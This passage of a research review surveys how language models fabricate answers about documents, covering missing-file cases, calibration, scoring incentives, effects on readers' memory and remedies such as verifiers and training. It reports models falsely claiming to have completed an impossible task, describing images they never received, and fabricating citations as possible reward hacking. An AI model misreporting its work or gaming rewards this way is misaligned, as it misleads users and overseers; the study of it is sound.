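A model can be good at finding facts and still bad at noticing that one is missing. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B both answered about 90% of questions about a single document correctly when the answer was there. On trap questions, where the answer was missing, GLM 4.5 Air fabricated one 3.4% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B did so 49.5% of the time. Size did not explain the difference, as Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 3.1 8B both fabricated less often than the 70B model, at 26.5% and 40%. Roig suggests that some developers train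 their models to resist fabrication, which fits the results, though the study did not examine how any model was trained.

### Files and images that never arrive

Sometimes the whole document is missing. Hetzscholdt's *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, an essay credited to Claude, describes several ways this can happen: a PDF may be a scanned image with no readable text, a long file may exceed the token limit, or a link may lead to a login page. The software around the model often doesn't pass on an error message, so the model may receive only the user's request and the file name. These are enough for it to write a typical summary of, for example, a quarterly report.

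OpenAI tested a similar case by deleting the images from prompts that asked about them. According to the essay, o3 answered confidently about the missing images 86.7% of the time and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time.

Supplied material can't have caused these errors, because there wasn't any. The request implied that an image existed, and that was usually enough for o3 to answer as if it did. The drop from 86.7% to 9% within one company's models also suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on training. That drop doesn't establish how often GPT-5 would notice a missing contract or a report that breaks off halfway through. A truncated file may be harder to notice, since the model has some real text to work from and no obvious sign that the rest is missing.

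Later models may not have kept the improvement. The essay cites an outside test in which GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible coding task in 29% of samples. But this result can't be compared with those for missing images, because it involves a different kind of false claim.

### A default to decline, and what switches it off

Research on direct questions offers one explanation for why a model answers instead of declining. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) examines features, which are patterns of activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku that correspond to particular concepts. A group of "can't answer" features was active by default. When researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for familiar names suppressed this group, and the model answered basketball. When they asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name, nothing suppressed the group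 and the model declined.

The researchers then activated the familiarity features artificially, and the model made up an answer about Batkin. They also found what looked like the same error occurring without intervention. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. His name was apparently familiar enough to switch off the default, even though the model lacked the specific fact.

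Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a similar mechanism in Google's Gemma models. Some internal features responded to films, cities, songs and athletes that the model could recall facts about, and others responded to ones that it couldn't. Strengthening the first kind made the model invent facts about unfamiliar names, and strengthening the second made it decline questions it could answer. Both studies showed cause and effect by changing the features, but they tested only questions about names, with no documents supplied.

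Supplied text might create the same false familiarity. A folder of memos about the Halden kettle makes the kettle a familiar subject within the context, even if no memo gives the figure the user wants. Joren and colleagues similarly suggest that any additional context may increase a model's confidence, but they measured only the models' answers. Nobody appears to have tested the idea by examining a model's internal activity.

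Researchers could test whether a document on the right topic suppresses a model's "can't answer" features by asking the model about an invented company. They would record those features when the model has no document, an unrelated document, and a document about the company that lacks the answer. If the idea is right, the document about the company would suppress the features, and reactivating them would make the model decline again.

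The behavioural results only partly fit the idea. Setiawan's models had five passages on closely related subjects and still almost always declined to answer, which is hard to explain if a familiar subject is enough to prompt an answer. In MisleadQA, 94% of the wrong answers that followed a near miss came from the supplied sentence, and only 6% from the other two wrong options. Copying the closest match explains this pattern better than a greater willingness to guess, which should have produced more varied answers.

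A model might copy a near miss because it overlooks the mismatch. Wang and colleagues checked this by asking the models separately whether each sentence applied to the question. The models correctly rejected only 62% of the near misses. Even when they rejected one, they chose its answer 20% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without it. Overlooking the mismatch therefore accounts for only some of the errors, although a model that notices a mismatch when asked about it may not notice it while answering.

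o3 may have described images that weren't there because its training rewarded guessing more than admitting that something was missing. Neither copying nor familiar text can explain that case. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that the later stages of training made models better at abstaining in general, but not on questions that left out necessary context.

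## Why are fabrications stated with confidence?

Models usually write an invented detail as flatly as one copied from a document. "Confidence" can mean the probability a model assigns to its words, the certainty its wording expresses, or the trust a reader places in the result. These can differ widely for the same sentence.

When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, it had probably spread its probability thinly over many dates, but each answer gave only a date and not the odds. Stating the odds would sound strange, as in Kalai and colleagues' example, "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th".

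An answer can also contain a hedge that doesn't apply to the part that is made up. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a revision of their 2025 paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for (the Production Guild of Great Britain). ChatGPT replied that the meaning depends on context, then offered the made-up "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common. The hedge was only about which meaning the user wanted.

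### Calibration

A language model can give a word a high probability even when the claim containing it is false. Once a model has written "Customers returned 350", the word "kettles" is almost certain to come next, whether or not 350 is the right number. Researchers therefore measure calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence in whole answers matches how often those answers are right. If a model gives 100 answers with 70% confidence and about 70 are right, it is well calibrated.

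A common measure is expected calibration error, which *NOVA* (2026) applies to the confidence that models state after reading retrieved passages. It sorts the answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

where N is the total number of answers, nₘ is the number in group m, accₘ is the share of that group that is right, and confₘ is the group's average confidence. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right, and gives 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 50% right. The error is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10, or 16 percentage points.

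Good calibration doesn't require accuracy, because a model that is right 10% of the time is perfectly calibrated if its confidence is always 10%. It also doesn't guarantee honest wording. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after the initial stage of training and less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers.

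### Why a trained model makes false statements

Kalai and colleagues argue that the initial stage, called pretraining, produces errors even if every sentence in the training data is true. They compare writing valid statements with recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements drawn from the same source as the training data, and half are plausible errors chosen at random. Any language model can take this test. It labels a statement valid if the probability it assigns to the statement is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The result is

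err ≥ 2 × err_test − |V| / |E| − δ

where err is the share of the model's own statements that are errors, err_test is the share of test items it labels wrongly, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is a weak measure of poor calibration. It compares the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold with their total probability in the training distribution.

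The inequality follows from the two mistakes a model can make on the test. If the model accepts an error, it has given that error a probability above 1/|E|, so it will sometimes write the error. If it rejects a valid statement, it has given that statement too little probability. When δ is near zero, the missing probability must go to other statements below the threshold, and almost all of it goes to errors when they far outnumber valid statements.

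A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |V| / |E| is about 0.5%. If the model mislabels 10% of the test items, the error rate of its statements will be at least 19.5% minus δ.

How many items it mislabels depends on the kind of fact. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but nobody can work out one person's birthday from other people's. Kalai and colleagues show that for facts like birthdays, the error rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Albert Einstein's birthday appears many times, so models seldom get it wrong.

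A model that always answered "I don't know" would never make an error, but it would predict text very poorly and have a large δ. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model whose probabilities were too high or too low overall could improve its predictions by rescaling them. Kalai and colleagues therefore consider these errors inevitable only for "base" models, which have had no training after pretraining. Later training can teach a model to decline to answer.

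### Why guessing pays

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that this scoring is a main reason fabrication persists through the later stages of training, because developers choose and tune models by their scores.

If a guess has probability p of being right and a wrong answer costs L points, the expected scores are

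guess = p − L × (1 − p)

abstain = 0

Guessing is therefore worthwhile whenever p is greater than L / (1 + L). Without a penalty, any chance of being right is enough.

| Penalty for an error | Guess if chance of being right is above | Expected score, 30% chance | Expected score, 60% chance | Expected score, 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
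| 3 | 75% | −1.80 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.00 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

AA-Omniscience's net score adds one point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, so it still rewards a guess that is 60% likely to be right. Many users would rather hear that the model isn't sure in that case.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests in 2025 and found that nine graded answers as simply right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its marking guide an abstention might still score lower than a passable answer that contains a fabrication. Grading by accuracy alone can favour a model that guesses over one that abstains. In published results on SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong, yet its accuracy was slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer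 errors because it often declined to answer.

In the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues also tested whether models adjust when told how their answers will be scored. They gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the SimpleQA questions and stated how much credit an abstention would earn. The models abstained more often as the credit rose, but under scoring equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four would have scored higher by declining every question. At a penalty of 3, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right, but each model was right on fewer than 75% of the questions it answered. This is good evidence of overconfidence on obscure questions, though it doesn't show that scoring in training caused it.

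### Which parts apply to supplied material

The result about facts that appear once in training applies only to knowledge a model stored during training. Last quarter's Halden sales may never appear in training data, but a model can copy the figure from a memo the user supplies.

Kalai and colleagues extend the inequality to prompts, which can include documents. A model that can't tell supported sentences from unsupported ones will therefore write some unsupported ones. This doesn't predict an error rate for summaries, because the rate depends on how often the model misclassifies sentences about the documents in question. The proof also assumes that users' prompts resemble the ones in training. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic, but they expect even more errors when it fails.

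One of their examples does have the answer in the prompt. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, partly because it reads the word in chunks such as "EEP" instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and found one D. In many synthesis errors, such as swapping the returns of two sales regions, the model probably also has the information it needs but mishandles it.

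The scoring argument also applies when a model has documents to work from. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when a search finds no clear answer. For longer answers, though, the incentive depends on whether the user asked for the doubtful claim. Suppose a judge fails any answer with an unsupported claim, as in the FACTS Grounding test, and an answer would otherwise pass with probability q. Adding an optional claim that has a 60% chance of being supported lowers that probability to 0.6q, so the model does better to leave it out. If the user asked for the claim, an answer without it fails for evasiveness, and guessing raises the probability from zero to 0.6q. A judge that rewards detail without checking it would favour the claim in both cases.

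### Objections to the incentive account

Training can change how often a language model declines to answer. GPT-5 mini declined two thirds of the direct questions in the FACTS suite, and researchers have found features inside Claude that make it decline by default. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the idea that rewards are the root cause of confident fabrication. It argues that a model must always produce a continuation and has no internal mechanism for withholding one, so what OpenAI calls guessing is all that a model can do. The paper is right that nothing in text generation itself checks a claim, but a model that must produce a continuation can still produce "I don't know".

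A more serious problem is the lack of direct evidence. Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different scoring rules to see which fabricated more. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) therefore treats the claim that rewards favour answering as a hypothesis, and calls for experiments that randomly assign rewards. The existing evidence is mixed. *AbstentionBench* found that the later stages of training generally improved abstention, which is hard to reconcile with the simple account that those stages teach models to guess.

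Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested the incentive account on made-up references. With hypotheses fixed in advance, the study asked 12 open models at different stages of training 900 questions about law, medicine and science. Fabrication rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after further training. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the further-trained models but reduced it in the base models, and the two changes differed by 47.8 percentage points.

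The increase could come from a reward for looking well sourced. A scoring model given only surface features of the citations, not whether the works existed, rated the further-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they had more citations. But fabrication did not rise most where the incentive for it was strongest, contrary to Naboulsi's prediction. Ordinary instruction-following could also explain the results, since a model trained to follow instructions will produce citations when asked. Naboulsi's verdict on whether reward is the cause is "possibly, but not proven". The fabrication rates are also uncertain, because the judge model sometimes failed to confirm that real works existed.

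### Calibration with and without documents

Useful documents can improve calibration, and irrelevant ones can make it worse. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025), researchers varied how many of the supplied passages helped answer a factual question. Calibration was worse with ten unhelpful passages than with no passages. It was extremely good with one helpful passage among nine unhelpful ones, and adding ten more unhelpful passages made no significant difference.

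When every passage was unhelpful, the models' confidence became more spread out, but their accuracy generally fell, even on questions they could answer from memory. This fits the tests of missing information, in which models often copied an answer from a passage about the wrong year or place. A user whose documents lack the answer is therefore likely to get a less accurate answer and a less reliable indication of how far to trust it.

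Evidence can also help a model judge how certain other people's claims are. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned the correct confidence level to 48.7% of scientific statements from memory and 89.3% when it could search for evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 45.0% to 88.3%. The test measures how well a model rates the support for a statement, not how well it judges whether its own answer is likely to be right.

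In these tests, the model gives one short answer or one rating at a time. Nobody appears to have measured, claim by claim, whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy in a long summary of several documents. Models that are well calibrated when given a helpful passage may therefore not be well calibrated when synthesising.

### How synthesis can hide doubt

A synthesis usually combines claims with very different levels of support. Asked about the Halden memos, a model might write: "Sales reported 4,200 kettles and finance reported 3,850 net of returns, so customers returned 350." If each reported figure has a 99% chance of being right and the inference has a 60% chance, the average for the three claims is 86%. Even if the model gave that average, the reader wouldn't know that the last claim is the one to check.

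The requested format may also remove doubt. Minutes record decisions, abstracts state findings, and discharge summaries give patients instructions, all without hedging. A model that has learned these conventions may fill a gap with whatever usually appears there, as GPT-4 may have done when it added standard advice about returning to hospital.

In Naboulsi's experiment, asking for citations raised fabrication by 28.4 points more than asking for an equally long answer did, or 12.6 points more under the original analysis plan, so length alone doesn't explain the increase. But those questions came without documents. In Zyskind's test, which did supply papers, GPT-6 Astra's ordinary answers seldom stated plainly that a research question was unstudied, although the model could report this when asked separately.

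Neither study varied the form of the writing while keeping the documents and facts the same. To test the effect of form directly, researchers could ask a model to present the same material as formal minutes, an informal email and a list of claims with the evidence for each, then count the unsupported claims and expressions of doubt in each version.

The true statements around an error can also make it more believable. If one claim in a 20-claim summary is false, a reader who checks five at random has a 75% chance of finding all five correct. The reader then has good reason to trust the summary more, although the error is still there. How much such checks raise readers' trust in the remaining claims seems to be an open question.

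### What a confident summary does to its readers

In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) tested whether errors in summaries change what people remember. They first examined how well models summarise videos, then showed people a video and later gave them a summary of it.

The videos were two 25-second animations in which a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian. They differed mainly in the road sign, a stop sign in one and a yield (give way) sign in the other. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarised each video five times. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), the prompt asked for a factual, neutral summary of at least 300 words, without speculation.

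Each of the 20 summaries contained between 7 and 21 errors. On average, they left out 51.6% of the central details, and 19 never mentioned that the car hit the pedestrian. Sixty per cent added something that wasn't in the video, such as extra vehicles or pedestrians, and 65% got an important detail wrong. One stated that the pedestrian did not enter the road.

These rates come from two short clips and one prompt, so they are weak evidence about video summaries in general. The length requirement may also have encouraged padding, because 300 words is a lot for 25 seconds in which only one important thing happens.

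For the memory experiment, the researchers edited a ChatGPT-written summary to name either the right sign or the wrong one. Participants watched a video, read a summary 24 to 48 hours later, and then answered 12 two-choice questions about the video. The analysis included 328 people. Among those who read an accurate summary, 83.6% remembered the sign correctly, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one.

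That gap of almost 39 points probably overstates the damage, because an accurate summary could also have reminded people of the right sign. The 44.8% figure also doesn't establish that the misled group did worse than chance, although SmarterArticles suggests they did. If half the participants were in that group, the figure is too close to 50% to rule out guessing. But participants remembered the rest of the video well, so it would be surprising if nearly everyone had forgotten the sign. More likely, some remembered it and others adopted the one in the summary.

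Participants answered an average of 91.4% of the other 11 questions correctly, according to *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях* (Хусаинов, 2026), a Russian news report on the study. Knowing the text came from an AI made no significant difference. Among people who read the wrong sign, 46.3% of those told that an AI had written the summary answered correctly, compared with 43.4% of those told that a professional transcriber had.

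The effect isn't specific to AI. In 1978, Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues described a stop sign as a yield sign to witnesses of a staged accident, and found that this made the witnesses' later recognition less accurate. The new study shows that a summary written mostly by a model can do the same. This matters when the person checking a summary was present at the event. For example, if reading a note of a consultation changes what the doctor remembers, the doctor can't reliably check the note from memory.

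The memory scores measure accuracy, not how confident people were. An MIT Media Lab overview reports that AI-edited images and videos increased both false memories and people's confidence in them, but those experiments did not use written summaries.

Readers may also fail to notice how much a summary has influenced them. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 people AI summaries and customer reviews of products in different orders. Whichever came first influenced their opinions most, and only customer reviews could displace a first impression. Participants said they preferred the reviews, but often underestimated how much the AI summaries had swayed them.

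## Which remedies work, and by how much?

Users can word the request more carefully or check the answer afterwards, and developers can change the model's training or have it reason for longer before answering. Each of these remedies reduces fabrications in some tests, but several also remove correct content or make the model decline questions it could have answered.

### Instructions

An instruction to use only the supplied material works best when the request points to a particular fact. In Jeripity Venkata's study, it made all five models give the document's answer to such requests nearly every time, but only halved the rate of silent corrections in summaries. Vectara's test prompt forbids inference and internal knowledge, yet GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 each fabricated in more than 10% of their summaries of the newer articles.

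Telling a model in general terms to be accurate can backfire, as it did for most models in Peters and Chin-Yee's study. The rest of the set-up also affects the output, as the wide spread in Asgari and colleagues' results showed. A user who regularly summarises the same kind of document could therefore try several prompts on a few documents they know well.

The prompt can also allow the model to say that the answer isn't there. *AbstentionBench* tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. In one, a dog's owner asks how much of a drug to give at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A standing instruction that described when not to answer made models abstain more often, without significantly increasing the share of abstentions that were unnecessary.

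Giving a model permission to decline doesn't always prevent fabrication when it has documents to work from. In Belém and colleagues' test, GPT-4o often summarised subtopics that were absent from the documents, even though the prompt told it how to decline.

A model can decline to answer and still fabricate information. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked 23 models about invented terms, events, creative works and places, without supplying any documents. They read 64 responses in which a model had declined to answer and found fabricated information in 11. One model said the "Delta Air train crash" was not widely known, then described a collision involving a shuttle train at Los Angeles airport.

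Models also fabricated less when asked whether a thing existed than when the question assumed that it did. Across the six models that Jung and Gonen tested most fully, the fabrication rate was 16.2% when they asked whether a thing existed and 33.4% when they asked what it meant. By analogy, "Do the memos give a return rate?" should be safer than "What return rate do the memos give?", though the study did not test questions about documents.

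### Quoting before writing

Asking a model to extract the relevant passages before it writes should keep its answer close to the source. Yuan and Zhang (2025) tested a version of this in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*. GPT-4.1 first picked out the most important sentences in a text, then wrote a summary using both the text and those sentences.

Human raters gave these summaries 3.98 out of 5 for faithfulness, the lowest score among the five systems they rated, and only 2.77 for completeness. For an article on cutting vegetables, the extracted sentences left out the last step, slicing the pieces into sticks, and so did the summary. A judge model gave the same system 4.99 for faithfulness, so an automatic test would have missed the problem.

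Extraction worked much better in Du and colleagues' experiment, where it nearly doubled Mistral's accuracy on long maths problems. The task may explain the difference, because a maths problem determines which sentences matter, whereas for a summary the model has to select them, and anything it doesn't extract is likely to be left out. Quoting first therefore seems better suited to specific questions than to open-ended summaries. The user can also search the document for each quotation, which reveals copying errors but not omissions.

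### Checking each claim

A verifier is a program that compares a finished answer with its source. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a small one, with 770 million parameters, that takes one sentence of the answer and one document and returns a score. A score above 0.5 counts as supported. With several documents, it accepts a sentence if at least one of them supports it:

verdict(c) = max over j of M(Dⱼ, c)

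where c is the sentence, Dⱼ is the j-th document, and M is 1 for supported and 0 for unsupported.

The researchers built the training examples to require close reading. GPT-4 wrote pairs of sentences that support a fact only when combined, and a document that contained both. The researchers then made a second document without one of the sentences, so that it looked much like the first but did not support the fact.

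MiniCheck scored 74.7% in balanced accuracy across ten human-labelled datasets, against 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking about 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

Many verifiers first split each sentence into single facts. Splitting changed GPT-4's score by only 0.3 points and lowered MiniCheck's by 1.4, while multiplying the cost by two to four. It can still help a reader narrow down which part of a sentence lacks support.

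The formula is poorly suited to synthesis because a true claim may depend on several documents. No single Halden memo supports the true claim that the sales count is 350 higher than the finance count, so MiniCheck would probably reject it. Joining the memos into one document would fix this, but the ten datasets don't test claims whose evidence is spread across documents.

Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, describe a newer system built by their company, Genstrata. It breaks a claim into parts and asks two fast models a question with fixed answers about each part. A third, slower model joins in unless the first two are both confident that the document supports the claim. The system starts at even odds and multiplies them by a limited factor for each answer:

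odds of support = 1 × r₁ × r₂ × …

If two answers each multiply the odds by 4, the odds become 16 to 1, or a 94% chance. Evidence against the claim counts only when two models agree on it.

The system scored 79.5% on an enlarged version of the same collection, level with the best single model. Its average on the original ten datasets works out at 78.7%, only four points above MiniCheck's score from two and a half years earlier. Requiring two models to agree involves a trade-off. The full system wrongly rejected supported claims less often than the third model alone, by 2.7 percentage points, but it also caught unsupported claims less often, by 2.0 points.

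Each of the two fast models alone accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones. If a model writes 1,000 claims, of which 20 are unsupported, a checker with those rates would catch about 13 of the 20, miss seven and wrongly flag 108 supported claims. The user would have to review about 121 claims instead of 1,000, and the share of unsupported claims would fall from 2% to about 0.7%.

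Agreement between checkers is more informative. When both fast models were highly confident that a claim had support, they were right 98.7% of the time, but this applied to only a fifth of the claims.

### Citations that do not support the claim

Citations make an answer easier to check, but a real citation can still fail to support the claim. In one example from *MiniCheck*, a summary of an interview about delayed flights states that some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". In the interview, the expert disagrees about labour but accepts the point about weather. A link to the interview would lead to the right passage, but a reader who skimmed it might still accept the whole sentence.

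In Fan and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.5 made this kind of error more often than it invented a source when answering research questions with web search. Hobbs and Hinson give an example from their own company, where someone sent an AI-drafted message without checking it. The message credited a lawyer with an appeal decision that he had written about but never litigated.

### Reading the model's attention

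Another type of detector looks at the model's internal activity while it writes. *Lookback Lens* (2024) uses the balance of attention between the input and the answer so far. As *LEMON* (2026) explains, the method computes two averages for each attention head and each new token: a, the attention per token of input, and b, the attention per token already written. The lookback ratio is

a / (a + b)

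Suppose an attention head gives 60% of its attention to 1,000 input tokens and 40% to 100 tokens of the answer. Its average attention is 0.0006 per input token (a) and 0.004 per answer token (b), so the ratio a/(a + b) is 0.13. A simple classifier learns which patterns of these ratios across the heads tend to accompany fabrications.

The detector can also guide the writing. The model produces eight candidate versions of the next stretch of text, and the system keeps the one the detector rates best. This reduces fabrications, but it can't help if all eight candidates are wrong.

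The classifier needs 1,000 to 2,000 marked examples and access to the attention weights, which users of commercial chatbots don't have. It may also miss errors in combining facts, because a model that swaps the returns for South and West might attend closely to the memos throughout.

### Training

Reinforcement learning makes highly rated responses more likely, so the result depends on what the rating covers. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports that small reasoning models can answer a question about a passage correctly even when their reasoning includes steps that the passage doesn't support. A reward for the final answer reinforces those steps as well, so the paper proposes rewarding each step for its faithfulness to the passage.

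A model trained with a crude reward can learn a shortcut. In *ThinknCheck* (2026), a small verifier trained on worked examples of reasoning scored 78.1% on the enlarged collection. Further training with a simple reward lowered the score to 74.2%, because the verifier became more likely to accept any claim that reused the document's wording. A writing model rewarded by such a verifier might learn to repeat phrases from a document without preserving their meaning.

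Training examples can have a large effect. In Longpre and colleagues' early experiment, adding passages with altered answers to one model's training data nearly eliminated its use of memorised answers. But the model only had to give short answers, and the test passages were altered in the same way as the training passages.

Training can improve or reduce abstention. *AbstentionBench* compared versions of Tülu 3, an open model, saved after successive training stages. Learning from example responses and then from human preferences generally improved abstention. However, abstention on questions with missing context fell sharply after the model learned from example responses, perhaps because the examples included few such questions. A final stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers, mainly in mathematics, reduced abstention overall.

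Commercial models have improved much more. GPT-5 was far less likely than o3 to describe missing images, and GPT-6 Astra guessed much less than its predecessor on direct questions. But the models in each pair differ in many ways, so these comparisons don't show which training method was responsible.

### The case against extended reasoning

In early 2025, Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* reported higher fabrication rates for four reasoning models than for their ordinary counterparts, although a reasoning model could use its extra steps to look for evidence and catch its own mistakes. On the older set of short articles, DeepSeek-R1 fabricated in 14.3% of its summaries and DeepSeek-V3 in 3.9%. QwQ fabricated in 16.1% and Qwen2.5 in 3.0%, while the OpenAI and Google pairs each differed by less than one percentage point.

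The size of the gap depends heavily on the judge. Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* compares the company's detector, HHEM, with pairs of general models that used the FACTS Grounding test's marking method.

| Share of summaries marked as fabricated | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | GPT-4o | o1 (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 3.9% | 14.3% | 1.5% | 2.4% |
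| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 4.4% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.0% | 3.1% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.7% | 3.9% | 1.9% | 1.4% |

R1 did worse than V3 whoever judged, but by about 1.5 times instead of nearly four. For the OpenAI models, the order reversed.

The evidence on abstention is harder to dismiss. *AbstentionBench* compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that abstention was 24% lower on average after reasoning training. The reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their intermediate steps but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models show internal signs that a question is unanswerable but still don't abstain.

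Jung and Gonen also conclude that reasoning models fabricate more, but their comparison is weaker because the models differ in many ways besides reasoning. When asked what an invented term meant, DeepSeek-R1 32B, a reasoning model, made up an answer 67% of the time. Among non-reasoning models, Llama 3.1 8B did so 26% of the time and Gemma 3 12B did so 87% of the time.

### Testing the explanations

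Longer summaries alone are unlikely to explain R1's high rate, although each extra claim is another chance of an error. If every claim is equally likely to be wrong, independently of the others, R1 would need to write nearly four times as many claims as V3 to raise the rate from 3.9% to 14.3%, which is implausible for concise summaries of such short articles. Longer summaries aren't always less faithful, either. In Yuan and Zhang's study, human raters judged GPT-5's summaries the least concise of the five systems but the most faithful.

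The reasoning text itself doesn't seem to be the cause. When Vectara gave V3 the reasoning that R1 had written about each article, V3's rate fell from 3.9% to 3.3%. Telling V3 to think step by step lowered the rate to 1.5%.

Added background knowledge explains much more. Vectara selected 50 pairs of summaries in which HHEM had passed one model's summary and failed the other's, and five people marked them.

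| Summaries, out of 50 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Any fabrication | 46 | 19 |
| Benign additions | 33 | 7 |
| Other fabrications | 13 | 12 |

Benign additions account for 26 of the 27 summaries that separate the two models. In one, R1 described *Weekly Idol* as a South Korean show, which is true but wasn't in the article. General judge models often missed such additions, which helps explain the smaller gap in their results. The sample probably exaggerates the pattern, because HHEM is good at detecting benign additions and the researchers chose cases on which its verdicts differed.

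R1's training may have encouraged these additions. Vectara's Ofer Mendelevitch blamed the model's fine-tuning rather than reasoning itself, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek hallucinates more than other AI models*. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes research that fits this view, in which models trained on both example responses and verifiable rewards fabricated less, while those trained on only one tended to fabricate more.

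Extra reasoning can also produce wrong inferences. In *HalluWorld*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of small artificial worlds with doors, fires and floods, then asked questions that a program could mark. They tested two Claude models with reasoning on and off, which isolates the effect of reasoning much better than comparing different models.

| Error rate | Opus 4.6, off | Opus 4.6, on | Sonnet 4.6, off | Sonnet 4.6, on |
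|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading what the description shows | 3.7% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Recalling earlier descriptions | 3.8% | 3.8% | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| Working out causes and outcomes | 20.1% | 25.2% | 19.7% | 24.0% |
| Recognising missing information | 3.4% | 3.4% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| All questions | 5.9% | 6.4% | 7.2% | 7.7% |

Reasoning cut reading errors by more than half but increased errors about causes and outcomes, so the overall rate barely changed. The tests used worlds with artificial rules, so the pattern may not hold for reports and contracts.

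Something similar can happen without documents. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) found that Qwen3 models sometimes answered a question correctly when they responded directly but incorrectly after thinking. It proposes judging the reasoning during training by whether it improves on the model's direct answer.

### The case for extended reasoning

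GPT-5, a reasoning model, scored 24 points higher on the Grounding test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* than GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model. In HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models*, GPT-5 received 100 out of 100 for staying consistent with instructions and context. A reasoning model can therefore handle documents well, but reasoning may not be the cause, because o3 and o4-mini, which are also reasoning models, had the two lowest Grounding scores.

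On Vectara's newer articles, GPT-4.1 did better than GPT-5, the reverse of their order on FACTS. GPT-5's hallucination rate was above 10%, while Hobbs and Hinson list GPT-4.1 at 5.6% in October 2026. The newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI were then at 6.5% to 19.2%, so newer models had not overcome the problem. The two tests reward different behaviour, since FACTS fails evasive answers, while Vectara forbids inference and strictly limits length.

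More reasoning doesn't always increase fabrication. In Jung and Gonen's test, GPT-OSS 20B made up the meaning of invented terms 55% of the time at its low reasoning setting and 41% at medium. For questions about where a term came from, the rate fell from 73% to 44%. But these figures exclude responses that ran out of space before reaching an answer, which happened often at higher settings, so the real improvement may be smaller.

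In other tests, more reasoning effort improved some results and worsened others. *AbstentionBench* raised one model's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens. The model's accuracy improved, but it abstained about as often on one set of maths problems and less often on another. Results for o1 were mixed. Yuan and Zhang found that automatic faithfulness scores fell as they raised GPT-5's reasoning level, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash the result depended on the text and the scoring method. For scientific papers, one score was best with a small reasoning budget and another with the largest.

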